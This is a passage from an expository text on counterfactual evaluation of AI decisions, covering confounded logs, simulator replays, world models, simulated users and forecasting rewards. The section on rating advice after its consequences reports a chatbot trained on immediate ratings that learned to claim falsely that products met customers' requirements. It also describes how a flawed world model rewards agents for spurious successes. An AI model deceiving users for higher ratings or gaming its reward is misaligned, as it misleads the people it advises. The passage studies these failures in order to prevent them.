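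*Sensitivity analysis* allows for confounding up to a limit. The analyst sets a maximum for how strongly unrecorded factors could have influenced the choice, then calculates the range of answers that remain possible. Hess and colleagues use a limit called Γ (gamma), the largest factor by which the unrecorded information could have multiplied or divided the odds of choosing an option. In the original log, the odds of choosing A were 1 to 9. If Γ is 2, the true odds for a particular order could have been as low as 1 to 18 or as high as 2 to 9, which is a probability between about 5% and 18%.

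This limits how much B's orders could have differed from A's. A was late on 20% of its own orders, so with a Γ of 2 it would have been late on between 10% and 40% of B's. Its on-time rate over all 200 orders is then between 0.62 and 0.89. The table shows the ranges for other values of Γ, ignoring sampling error.

| Limit on confounding (Γ) | A's on-time rate | B's on-time rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 0.80 | 0.70 |
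| 1.5 | 0.71 to 0.86 | 0.69 to 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.62 to 0.89 | 0.67 to 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.22 to 0.94 | 0.64 to 0.72 |
| No limit | 0.08 to 0.98 | 0.63 to 0.73 |

The ranges for A and B begin to overlap when Γ reaches 1.5, so a firm that thinks Γ could be as high as 2 can't be sure that A is better. Hess and colleagues recommend choosing the policy with the best worst case. When Γ is 2, that policy is B, with a worst case of 0.67 compared with 0.62 for A. This rule favours whichever option the firm already uses most, because the log leaves less uncertainty about it. Unnecessarily wide ranges would make the firm even more cautious, so Hess and colleagues derive the narrowest range that each value of Γ allows.

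Choosing Γ is the weak point of the method, because its value can't be determined from the log, so analysts rely on knowledge of the field or rules of thumb. Even a modest hidden preference can imply a large Γ. Accounting for the buyer who chose A for 5% of easy orders and 15% of hard ones would require a Γ of about 2.1.

### Adding a small experiment

Logs of language-model use are often confounded because users choose their own models. A reader who likes short summaries may pick a model known for brevity and also rate its summaries highly. The ratings then partly reflect who chose the model. In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) address this by separating what a model would have written from how users would have rated that text.

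Anyone with access to the models can rerun each one on a stored prompt, but the user's reaction cannot be replayed. Jin and Syrgkanis therefore run a small experiment that assigns models to users at random, and use it to estimate r*(x, m), the average rating of output m for prompt x. They prove that a model's value for that prompt is the average of r*(x, m) over the outputs the model generates when rerun. The experiment and the regenerated outputs are enough to identify this value without the confounded log, although the log can reduce the estimation error.

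The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The regenerated outputs must follow the same distribution as the outputs users would really have received, and must fall within the range of outputs in the experiment.
- A given user must rate a given output in the same way in the experiment as in ordinary use.
- The user's unrecorded traits must not affect the output once the prompt and model are fixed. This fails in longer conversations, where a user's tastes influence the next message and so the next answer.
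- The model must affect the rating only through its output. If users can see the model's name and trust some brands more than others, this fails too.
- To estimate a model's average value across prompts, the experiment must also cover the same mix of prompts as the population of interest.

Jin and Syrgkanis tested several ways of using the log on summaries that 20 models wrote of 48 news articles. They measured *regret*, the average loss in score from recommending a model other than the best one for each article. With 20 experimental ratings and 2,000 logged ones, the experiment alone gave a regret of 0.0170, and the best method that used the log gave 0.0128. With 200 experimental ratings, the experiment alone gave 0.0121, slightly better than any method that used the log. A method that used only the log had a regret of 0.0128 in both cases, so confounding did little harm to these recommendations,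 though someone who had only the log could not have known that.

The doubly robust correction also had mixed results here. It reduced the typical error in a model's estimated value from 0.048 to 0.039 when the reward model came from the log, but raised it from 0.08 to 0.16 when the reward model came from the experiment alone, because a small experiment made the correction noisy. A doubly robust estimate needs only one of its two ingredients to be right, but it can still be inaccurate when there is little data.

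The summaries were real, but Jin and Syrgkanis created both the log and the experiment by resampling those summaries under rules they chose. They say a company should still confirm its choice of model with a live randomized trial.

### A log from seven people

Real logs can be far smaller than these examples suggest. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) studied an AI health coach that could answer directly or use tools, such as a web search or a program that analysed the user's health data. Seven students rated 280 of its replies. The coach hadn't recorded its propensities, so the researchers estimated them from its behaviour. They compared several policies, including always using a tool and never using one.

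Always using a tool had the highest estimated total reward, at 0.304 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.524). Never using one scored 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198), but the two intervals overlap. The ranking also depended on how the researchers defined the reward. Never using a tool scored slightly higher on user satisfaction and on the unweighted measure of tool results and engagement. Always using one scored higher only on the total reward, which weighted these components differently for users with high and low health literacy.

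The average also hid differences between users. For people with low health literacy but high confidence in their own abilities, always using a tool reduced both measures, and estimated satisfaction fell by 1.4 standard deviations. This is a good reason to examine subgroups before adopting a policy that looks better on average. But with seven people in four groups, at least one group has only one member, so a subgroup result may describe a single student.

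### From a policy to a single decision

Even a large log with random choices shows only how a policy would perform across many cases. The supplier log shows that always choosing A would have delivered about 80% of such orders on time. If one of those orders went to B and arrived late, this estimate doesn't show whether A would have delivered it on time. Even putting limits on the probability that A would have done so requires a separate argument about individual counterfactuals.

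Some methods come closer to predicting the outcome of an individual case. Taufiq developed one that predicts a range of outcomes under a new policy, given the facts of a particular situation. For a new order, it might give a 90% chance that delivery from A will take three to nine days. This helps a firm that worries about unusually long delays, which an average would hide. But the range still describes outcomes across orders that look alike in the records. If the firm records only whether a delivery was on time, and A is on time in 80% of similar cases, a 90% range has to include both on-time and late delivery.

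The range also doesn't account for anything the buyer knew but didn't record. If the buyer had heard about a strike vote at A, the relevant comparison is with orders placed just before a strike, and the log may contain none.

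## Can a simulator replay the situation?

A log of past orders can show how a policy performs on average, but the firm can't go back to one of those orders and try the other supplier. A simulator, a computer model of how a situation unfolds, can restart from the same point any number of times. The firm could place a simulated order with A, then return to the same morning and place it with B. What it would learn depends on whether the chance events are also the same in both runs.

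### Fresh luck and same luck

In a *fresh-luck replay*, the simulator draws new chance events for every run, such as storms, strikes and port closures. If its probabilities are right, A delivers on time in 80% of runs and B in 70%. These are the expected results given what the adviser knew, so fresh-luck replay measures decision quality.

In a *same-luck replay*, the simulator keeps the events that occurred and changes only the choice. This shows what difference the choice made to one order. If a flood closed every road to the warehouse, A would have been late too, so choosing B did no harm, though B was still the worse decision by 0.1.

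The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a three-step method for same-luck questions. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the steps as abduction, action and prediction. Suppose the firm chose B, and the goods were late because a port closed. The firm's simulator makes three assumptions:

- The port closes during one order in eight.
- B ships by sea. It is always late when the port is closed and on time for 80% of orders when the port is open, which makes 70% overall.
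- A delivers by road. It is on time for 85% of orders when the port is open but only 45% when it is closed, because diverted freight blocks the roads. This makes 80% overall.

The firm can now work out what A would have done:

1. *Abduction* means inferring the hidden conditions from what happened. The firm knows that the port closed, so the probability of a closure rises from one in eight to certainty.
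2. *Action* means changing the choice and nothing else. The firm replaces B with A and keeps the port closed.
3. *Prediction* means running the model forward. A would have been on time with probability 0.45.

If the firm knew only that B was late, the probability of a closure would be 5/12, and the answer for A would be 0.68. If the firm skipped abduction, the answer would be 0.80, as in a fresh-luck replay. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) makes the same distinction. The method gives the effect of an action in general unless it includes abduction, which lets it answer questions about a case that someone has already observed.

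The answer of 0.45 still leaves some of the luck unknown, because B's late delivery gives no information about whether A had a lorry free that day. The answer also depends heavily on how the model represents chance, as *Patterns, predictions, and actions* warns, and several models that represent it differently may fit the same records equally well.

Keeping the chance events the same also reduces the computation needed to compare expected values. If the firm tests both suppliers against the same simulated port closures, instead of drawing separate ones for each, it needs about a fifth fewer runs to estimate the difference between them.

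Some developers call a simulator's output counterfactual even though the simulator skips abduction. In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied models that generate the video a car's camera would record after a given manoeuvre. In one example, a red car came out of a side street, and they asked what the camera would have recorded if the driver had accelerated. The usual method gives the model only the new manoeuvre and the video from before the red car appeared. The model then generates a plausible street in which the red car never emerges.

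Zhang and colleagues checked such predictions in a driving simulator, where they could rerun the same scene with the new manoeuvre. Two kinds of model failed to match the rerun. The match improved substantially when they transferred what the camera had recorded to the new viewpoint and used the model only to fill in the rest. Their analysis covers about a second of driving, which gives other drivers little time to react, whereas rivals have years to react to a merger.

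*World Models* (2026), a survey of such systems, concludes that a model must represent causes correctly, as well as predict accurately, for its counterfactuals to be reliable.

### A wholesaler that can restart from any morning

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) presents SMB Bench, a simulated fruit and vegetable wholesaler where an AI model does the buying for 90 days. Each morning the model reads the sales records and suppliers' quotes, places orders and updates its notes. Mistakes can take weeks to show. When stock runs out, the sales records don't show how much customers would have bought, and restaurants that receive incomplete deliveries may order less later. The simulator can restart from any morning and repeat the chance events that followed.

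Only 3 of 16 models earned more on average than a fixed buying rule. Models often identified a problem in their notes without acting on it. Bansal and colleagues examined 50 cases in which a product had been out of stock for at least a quarter of a week's opening hours and one of two OpenAI models had noted that it should stock more. The models raised their orders in only 8 of these cases. When the researchers replayed the cases and placed the larger orders described in the notes, net value for the quarter rose by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales. A log alone would have contained little evidence about those orders, because the models rarely placed them. But all 50 cases followed a shortage, so the result doesn't show that larger orders would raise net value in ordinary weeks.

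The researchers also used saved mornings to train an open model, Qwen3.8-27B. They took a morning between Day 60 and Day 85 of another model's quarter, restored the business to that state and had Qwen finish the quarter four times. A run scored 1 if its result was better than the original quarter's, and 0 otherwise. In one case the original quarter lost $3,632. Two of Qwen's runs lost less ($2,725 and $2,883) and two lost slightly more ($3,725 and $3,737), so training made the choices in the first two more likely. The original quarter and Qwen's four runs had the same history and later chance events, which removed much of the luck that makes two real quarters differ.

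A replay also has to run long enough. In an earlier attempt, Bansal and colleagues scored each morning's onion order separately. Training raised those scores but lowered profit over the 90 days. Products share lorries, storage and cash, so an onion order that scored well could still hurt the business.

They tested the trained model on a business it had not seen in training. Quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from 3 in 12 (25%) to 1 in 12 (8%). If training had made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear in more than half of such tests. The average result improved by $1,489, but with a standard error of $1,133, the true gain could be zero. The model still lost $4,495 a quarter on average. Its behaviour changed more. It withdrew its protection against incomplete deliveries 1.0 times a quarter, down from 5.8 before training.

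The test business followed the same simulated rules as the training businesses, so even a clear gain would have shown only that the training carried over to another business in this simulator. Whether the training would help a real wholesaler depends on how closely those rules match the behavior of real customers and suppliers.

### Rating advice after its consequences

People often rate advice before they know how it turned out. This causes a problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The model can earn a high rating by making the user expect a good result, even if the result is bad.

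Suppose a manager rates advice by the probability they assign to an on-time delivery. An adviser that recommends A and reports its true on-time rate of 80% gets a rating of 0.8. An adviser that recommends B and claims it delivers 95% of orders on time gets 0.95, so training favours the false claim.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed in *RLHS* that evaluators should see simulated consequences before they give a rating. The manager would choose a supplier, a simulator would generate a delivery, and the manager would rate the advice. Recommending A would now earn 0.8 on average and recommending B would earn 0.7, whatever the adviser had claimed about their reliability. The simulator must not receive the adviser's claims as input, because they could then influence the simulated delivery too.

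Liang and colleagues argue that this removes the incentive to mislead even if the simulator is inaccurate, because its errors don't depend on what the adviser tells the user. This is a good argument about exaggeration, but it doesn't guarantee good recommendations. If the simulator wrongly put B's on-time rate at 0.85, the adviser would learn to recommend B without exaggerating. The researchers also prove that, as the simulation gets longer, ratings approach those of an evaluator who sees every consequence. This limits only the error from stopping the simulation early, so ratings could still be wrong if the simulated consequences are.

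The method was tested on chatbots that advised simulated customers in a shop. Each customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and a choice of three products. Only the chatbot could see the products' features. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

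Training Llama-2-7B, a small model, on immediate ratings with a standard method produced an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but customers' average score was −0.71. The chatbot had learned to say that products met requirements when they didn't. Training with simulated hindsight lowered satisfaction to 0.41 and raised the score to +0.18. When the chatbot's own, weaker model simulated the outcomes, the score was still +0.12, which supports the claim that an imperfect simulator can help.

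A larger language model played both the customers and the evaluators in training, so the researchers also ran a study with 200 people. Each person was given a requirement, questioned one of two chatbots and decided whether to buy the product. They rated the chatbot right after deciding, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
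|---|---|---|
| First rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, from 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score for the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost equal, so no one could tell from them that one chatbot was misleading people. The experiment is good evidence that training on simulated customers can improve advice to real ones, at least in this shop. The participants were playing a role, though, and chose among prepared questions with prepared answers.

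The consequences of shopping are also unusually easy to simulate, because a table of features shows whether a television has 8K resolution. The restaurant and course-advice tests used similar tables. The course data listed features such as certification and mentoring, but not whether a student would finish the course or find work afterward. In the study with people, participants who bought nothing received no further information, so they could not learn in hindsight that a chatbot had talked them out of a suitable product. Liang and colleagues accept that decisions with long chains of consequences will need more elaborate simulations.

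### Fitting a simulator to scarce records

SMB Bench and the simulated shop run on rules that their designers wrote. A firm that wants to simulate real suppliers has to estimate the rules from its own records, and running the simulator a million times adds no information to those records. If the firm has never used supplier B, the simulated on-time rate for B is an assumption, and so is every result that depends on it.

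Searching for the best option makes such errors worse. Suppose 20 suppliers all have a true on-time rate of 0.75, and the firm has 20 past orders with each. If a simulator copies each supplier's past record, the highest rate it gives any supplier will be about 0.91 on average. The firm would expect switching to that supplier to raise its on-time rate by 0.16, when it would not raise it at all. The firm could correct much of this error by shrinking the estimates towards the overall average, but only if it did so before searching.

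A policy trained in a simulator can search many options, but it can also perform worse in the actual environment than one trained there. In *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?*, Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches using WebShop, an artificial online shop where an AI agent has to find and buy a product that meets a request. They trained one agent in the shop itself and another in a *world model*, a language model that predicts the next web page and whether the purchase succeeds. After 120 updates, the agent trained in the shop completed 65.0% of test tasks there, while the agent trained in the world model completed 51.5%.

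The world model misclassified more failures as successes as the agent trained in it. It did so for 37 of 1,024 attempts after 30 updates and for 131 after 75. The number of successes it misclassified as failures stayed between 8 and 12. Training rewards whatever the world model counts as success, so it can teach the agent to do things that succeed only in the world model.

One agent trained only in the actual shop for 30 updates, then used the shop for a random half of its tasks and the world model for the rest. After 150 updates, it completed 68.5% of 200 test tasks, compared with 63.5% for training only in the shop and 56.5% for training only in the world model. The lead over training only in the shop could be due to chance, but the agent did at least as well while using the shop 40% less.

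Mao and colleagues also looked for the best way to use a small number of checks. They chose groups of attempts in which correcting the simulator would probably change the learning signal most, and reran those attempts in the shop. The resulting agent completed 61.0% of tasks, compared with 53.5% when they chose the groups at random. This method requires a shop that can rerun any attempt, but a firm could check its supplier simulator only against the orders it really placed.

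Other results are more favourable. *From Word to World* (2025) found that agents succeeded about as often in text-based world models as in the real environments, even when room layouts changed or new kinds of room appeared. In *EnvACE* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), one model both chose actions and generated the environment's responses during training. The average score over three sets of outside tests rose from 28.5 to 32.9 for an eight-billion-parameter model, but only from 26.4 to 27.1 for a model half that size. Such a model can practise using what it already knows about how software tools respond, but it can't learn new facts from responses it invented, such as whether a particular supplier's drivers are about to strike.

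World models can also evaluate an agent before anyone uses it. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* describes a model trained only on logs from other agents. The researchers made worse versions of each new agent by replacing a quarter, half, three quarters or all of its actions with random ones. They then compared the world model's ranking of these versions with the ranking in the real environment. The rank correlation averaged 0.82 (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.48 for the best older method.

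Ranking these versions is easier than choosing between two good agents, because an agent that acts entirely at random is usually much worse than the original. Most of the comparisons had only five versions, so the individual correlations were very uncertain. A simulator can also rank options correctly but get their values badly wrong. If it gave on-time rates of 0.5 for supplier A and 0.4 for supplier B, it would rank the suppliers correctly, but the rates would be useless for deciding how much stock to keep in case of a late delivery.

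### Simulated people

Many decisions depend on how people respond, and people are hard to simulate. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play customers who needed help with flights or shop orders. Both groups had the same tasks and dealt with the same AI agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

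The simulated customers were easier to help than real people. They gave more of their details at the start and rarely complained. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of messages were polite, compared with 15% for people, and 1% were short, compared with 29%. Simulated customers also tended to rate the service more highly than people did. More capable models were not reliably more realistic, and in a small test, telling one model to behave more like a person made it less realistic overall. The difficulty of simulating people also led Cursor to train on real users.

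Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people to check the conclusions. This works for a customer-service agent because it will serve many more customers. A board can simulate its rivals' reactions to a merger, but it can't check the simulation by trying a smaller merger first.

Researchers also simulate whole online communities to test rules before a platform adopts them. In *From Plausible to Causal*, Goyal, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that believable conversations are not enough to support claims about a rule's effects. They imagine a program that replies to the first uncivil message in a discussion. In their hypothetical 1,000 simulated discussions, 30% turn into severe harassment without the program and 8% with it. Fresh-luck replay can supply this average effect, which a platform's designers might want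 to know. A moderator reviewing a discussion that went wrong has a same-luck question, which is whether the program would have prevented it.

Goyal and colleagues put the probability at 1 − 0.08/0.30, or 0.73. This figure depends on two assumptions. The first is that nothing about a discussion influenced whether it received the program, which a simulation can guarantee because the researchers decide where to use it. The second is that the program never provokes harassment in a discussion that would otherwise have stayed civil. This could easily be false if some users find its replies patronising, and 0.73 would then be only a lower bound.

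Even if both assumptions hold, the figure describes simulated people. Goyal and colleagues call such results "simulator-conditional". They propose testing simulators on measures whose real effects researchers have already studied, such as bans on the discussion site Reddit. If a simulator can't reproduce those effects, or at least rank them correctly, there is little reason to trust its predictions about a new rule.

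### From simulated orders to real warehouses

Inventory management provides some of the best evidence that gains in a simulator can carry over to reality. A retailer must decide how much of each product to order before it knows the demand. In *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics*, Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues (2023) trained a policy for a large online retailer by replaying its records with different orders. Because they assumed that orders didn't affect demand, prices or how much suppliers could provide, the simulator could do a same-luck replay, keeping those factors as recorded and recalculating stock and profit.

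Suppose customers wanted 100 units in a week when the retailer had only 80. In a replay with 120 units, the retailer sells 100 and keeps 20. But the sales records stop at 80, when the stock runs out, so the simulator has to estimate the missing demand. Supply records can also be incomplete. If a supplier sent 75 units of an order for 100, the simulator can assume the supplier would also have sent 75 of an order for 150. If the supplier sent all 100, the records don't show whether it could have sent 150. Andaz and colleagues trained a separate model to predict how much of an order would arrive and when.

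The policy then outperformed traditional inventory systems in a large real-world trial. The model of arrivals also made good predictions for the new policy's orders, although it had learned from orders placed under a different policy. *Deep Inventory Management* (2022), an earlier project, used the same kind of replay and tested its policy on 10,000 products for 26 weeks. Its researchers considered the results promising.

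*DeepStock* (2026) describes reinforcement learning's record in inventory control as mixed, because standard methods can produce orders that are hard to interpret. Its developers built simple principles from inventory theory, such as ordering up to a target level, into the policy. By October 2025 their system managed replenishment for every product Alibaba sold on its consumer platform.

Retailers can compare thousands of products in a real trial, and one order for one product usually has little effect on the market. For the same reason, it is reasonable to replay a single supplier order against recorded events such as a port closure, which would have happened whichever supplier the firm chose. A merger, however, changes what other companies do. If a simulator removed the merger but kept the recorded events, rivals would still be reacting to a merger that never happened.

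## Can forecasting supply the missing reward?

A firm that orders from supplier B can only estimate what would have happened if it had ordered from A. But suppose an adviser is asked for the probability that B will deliver on time. The forecast doesn't affect when the delivery arrives, so once it does, the firm can score the adviser's forecast of 70% as well as forecasts the adviser could have made instead, such as 50% or 95%.

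*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which two AI agents used information from before June 11 to estimate the chance that Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by June 30, 2026. The researchers' own agent estimated 20% and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 35%. The answer was no, and both forecasts were scored against that one outcome.

This makes GRPO, which needs several attempts at the same problem, usable again. A model can research one question many times and reach a different probability each time, and every forecast can be scored against the same outcome. The forecasts can also be made from different dates, which is how *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,028 events into 3,965 forecasting tasks.

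All this requires that the forecast does not affect the event. If the buyer hears the 40% forecast, phones B and gets the order moved up the queue, the delivery no longer tests the original forecast. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists self-fulfilling predictions among the problems that AI forecasters could cause. The firm could keep the forecast secret until the goods arrive, but then nobody could use it to make a better decision.

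### The Brier score

Most of these projects base the reward on the *Brier score*, a penalty of (p − y)². Here p is the forecast, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the true chance is q, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term on the right comes from luck, and no forecaster can reduce it. The second is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. A rule with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*. Many plausible rules lack it. If the penalty were the absolute difference between p and y, a forecaster who believed 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%.

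Suppose B's true chance of delivering on time is 0.7. A forecast of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.21, and a forecast of 0.9 has 0.25. But whenever B is on time, which is 70% of the time, the 0.9 forecast gets the lower penalty (0.01 against 0.09). Its expected penalty is higher because it is penalized much more for a late delivery (0.81 against 0.49). The firm would need about 84 independent orders before the expected gap between the two forecasters reached two standard errors. Scoring both forecasts on the same outcome therefore lets the firm compare them without knowing how the alternative would have turned out, but luck can still favor the worse forecast.

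Lee and colleagues consider a less noisy target, the price on a prediction (betting) market. If the price is typically off by 0.1, it is as close to the true probability of 0.7 as the average of 21 outcomes would be. When there are many similar events, outcomes become the better target, because averaging removes luck but not a bias in the prices. A model trained only on prices will also struggle to beat them, and a decision like one firm's supplier order has no prediction market.

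### Training on questions with known answers

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a real-money prediction market. For each question, they picked a random date before the question closed and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model stated a probability, and its reward was the negative Brier score. A second round of training added 100,000 automatically generated questions. They tested the trained model on 1,265 later questions, averaging seven of its forecasts for each.

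| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Model after training | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

*Calibration error* is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Training on up to 110,000 outcomes closed about two-fifths of the distance between the original model and the market.

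*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had models do their own research on events that had not happened yet, whereas the model in that experiment read headlines that someone else had collected. Every evening the system selected 500 questions whose answers were likely to be known the next day. A model searched the web and made four separate attempts at each question, which the system stored. The next evening the system looked up the answers, calculated the rewards and updated the model. After eight days, three small models (three to eight billion parameters) had generally improved in accuracy, Brier score and calibration. They also did better on multiple-choice and numerical questions, although they had trained only on yes-or-no ones.

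Afifi and colleagues also trained an agent to search, but on 2,113 past Polymarket questions. It could make up to three web searches per question, read pages and look up financial data, but it could not see the market price. On 265 test questions it scored 0.254, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers present this as beating the larger model, but the difference is far too small to show that with 265 questions. More importantly, neither agent did better than always answering 50%, which would have scored 0.250. The questions were hard, with market prices between 10% and 90%, but the market itself scored about 0.189. Training had clearer effects on the agent's behavior. Its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, it answered nearly every question instead of 79% of them, and it made 2.25 search attempts per question instead of 3.8.

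Ye and colleagues tried to separate better research from better judgment. They saved the articles their agent found before and after training, then had several models forecast from each set. The newer articles improved the Brier score by 0.011 to 0.016. The trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06 when both used the same articles, and by 0.035 with no articles. (Their score adds up the errors on every possible answer, so it is higher than the other scores here.) Much of the gain therefore seems to come from stating more sensible probabilities in general. The trained agent still did worse than the market.

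### Drift towards 0% and 100%

Standard GRPO's last step divides by the group's standard deviation, which creates a flaw that matters little in mathematics but a lot in forecasting. Suppose a model makes four forecasts of whether B's delivery will be on time, and the true chance is 0.7. The table shows each forecast's reward relative to the group's average.

| Forecast | If on time | If late | Average | Average after dividing |
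|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.085 | +0.215 | +0.005 | −0.66 |
| 0.7 | −0.015 | +0.085 | +0.015 | −0.03 |
| 0.8 | +0.035 | −0.065 | +0.005 | +0.32 |
| 0.9 | +0.065 | −0.235 | −0.025 | +0.38 |

Training favours 0.7 on average without the division, as it should, but favours 0.9 with it. When the delivery is on time, the four rewards are close together, so dividing by their small standard deviation magnifies the slight gain from overconfidence. When the delivery is late, the rewards are far apart, so the division shrinks the large loss. The distortion grows as the model's forecasts move upwards.

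*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) demonstrated this with artificial questions in 20 categories, each with a known chance of "yes". The model trained with standard GRPO gave the lowest available probability, 1%, to every category below 50% and the highest, 99%, to every category above 50%. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. Both versions picked the more likely answer equally often, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the fault. In Turtel and colleagues' experiment, 39.3% of the forecasts from standard GRPO were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without the division.

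Removing the division can cause other problems. Some of the modified model's answers mixed Chinese with English or turned into gibberish, so Turtel and colleagues added penalties for both. They also showed the model each question only once, in chronological order, because a model that sees a question again can memorise what happened.

Lee and colleagues raise the more basic worry that a model can earn a good reward on a yes-or-no question without sound reasoning. A model that assigns a 95% probability to an event for a foolish reason scores very well if the event happens. Some developers reward the quality of the reasoning separately, using a written rubric.

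### Leaked answers, late answers and shared causes

Forecasting questions about past events are plentiful, but their answers are already on the internet. Lee and colleagues describe how early evaluations overstated how well AI models forecast, because the models had learned the outcomes in training or because searches returned articles from after the event. If answers leak in these ways during training, the model learns to recall or look up the answer instead of weighing evidence.

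Afifi and colleagues used three filters. One blocked prediction-market sites, one removed search results and lines of text dated after the cutoff, and one had another AI model judge whether each remaining result revealed the answer. Filters can also remove legitimate evidence. In the Iran example, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to read a page that the filters blocked because it contained a date after the cutoff, so the agent had to rely on older reports.

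FutureWorld avoids leaks by asking about events that haven't happened yet, so it has to wait for the answers. Over five days, an average of 35.65% of its questions had no retrievable answer at the scheduled time, because some sources were slow to publish and some events had been postponed or cancelled. Discarding those questions, as the system did, wastes data and can bias training if late answers differ from prompt ones. For example, if a firm checked each order the day after its deadline and discarded any with no recorded delivery, only on-time orders would remain, and its forecaster would learn to give every order a 100% chance of arriving on time.

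The one-day limit also restricts what the models can practise on. A question about whether a merger will raise profits takes years to resolve, and by then the model that made the forecast will be out of date.

Large question sets also contain less information than their size suggests. One FutureWorld question asked whether the highest temperature in Dallas on April 18 would be between 84 and 85°F. A similar question for each neighbouring range would add little, because the same temperature reading would answer them all. Han and colleagues therefore group similar questions and keep one from each group, which cuts a typical day's supply from about 2,000 to 500. Questions that look different can still share a cause. For example, one election can affect a currency, a court case and a trade deal.

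Forecasts of one event made on several dates have the same problem. Ye and colleagues' test set contained 797 forecasts of 230 events. If the errors on a single event have a correlation of 0.5, those forecasts carry about as much information as 357 independent ones. The researchers allowed for this by resampling whole events when they calculated their margins of error. Training on several dates per event still helped, lowering the model's Brier score to 0.626, compared with 0.668 for one date per event. The extra dates gave the model practice with different amounts of evidence, but no new outcomes.

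### Do better forecasts make better bets?

Evidence that forecasting training improves decisions is thin. Most of it comes from betting, where each forecast leads to an obvious choice. A Polymarket contract pays $1 if the event happens, so a trader who thinks the chance is higher than the price should buy.

Turtel and colleagues simulated one small bet on each of their 1,265 test questions. Their trained model made $52 on bets costing $433, while o1 made $39. Nearly all the profit came from questions priced between 40 and 60 cents. When prices were near 0 or 100 cents, betting against the market did no better than chance. The simulation assumed every bet would go through within a cent of the last quoted price, which may not be true in a thinly traded market. The test shows that the model's forecasts contained information the prices did not reflect.

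A better Brier score doesn't guarantee a better bet. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) gives an example in which an event's true chance is 0.6 and a bet on it is priced at 50 cents. One forecaster says 0.45 and the other says 0.9. The first is closer to the truth and has a lower expected Brier penalty, 0.26 compared with 0.33, but bets against the event and loses 10 cents on average. The second is much too confident, but bets on the event and gains 10 cents on average. Similarly, an adviser who puts supplier A at 0.74 and supplier B at 0.75 can be nearly right about both and still pick the wrong one.

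The rule for turning forecasts into bets can matter as much as the forecasts. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied five trading rules to the same archive of an AI agent's forecasts. Staking $10 on every apparent bargain lost 10.7%. Staking more where the forecast differed more from the price lost 55.5%. The paper's own system, which rejected doubtful bets and limited the stakes, gained 15.9%. The exact returns mean little, because there were at most 58 bets and some were still unresolved. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, much worse than always forecasting 50%. When forecasts are that poor, a large disagreement with the market usually means the forecast is wrong, so the second rule staked the most on the worst forecasts.

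Trials with real money have gone badly. In *Prediction Arena* (Wang et al., 2026), six leading models each traded $10,000 on the exchange Kalshi for 57 days, and all lost between 16% and 31%. In stock trading, *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) found no run with a significant alpha, and a simple trend-following rule earned more than every agent. Both papers tested general-purpose models, so the results don't show what forecasting training would have added.

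In the most direct test of training, described by Wang and colleagues, Jang and co-authors trained a model to predict a market more accurately, and its trading returns got worse. The most accurate agent lost 14.8%. However, it was rewarded for correct predictions, not for good probabilities, so a proper scoring rule might have done better. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that nobody has tested with real money whether the skill of one prominent forecasting model, trained partly on Brier rewards, carries over to trading.

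Even a clear success in betting would not show that the same approach works for supplier orders. A small bet has three advantages that a supplier order lacks: it doesn't affect the event, "yes" and "no" are the only choices, and the outcome reveals what the opposite bet would have earned.

### From a probability to a choice

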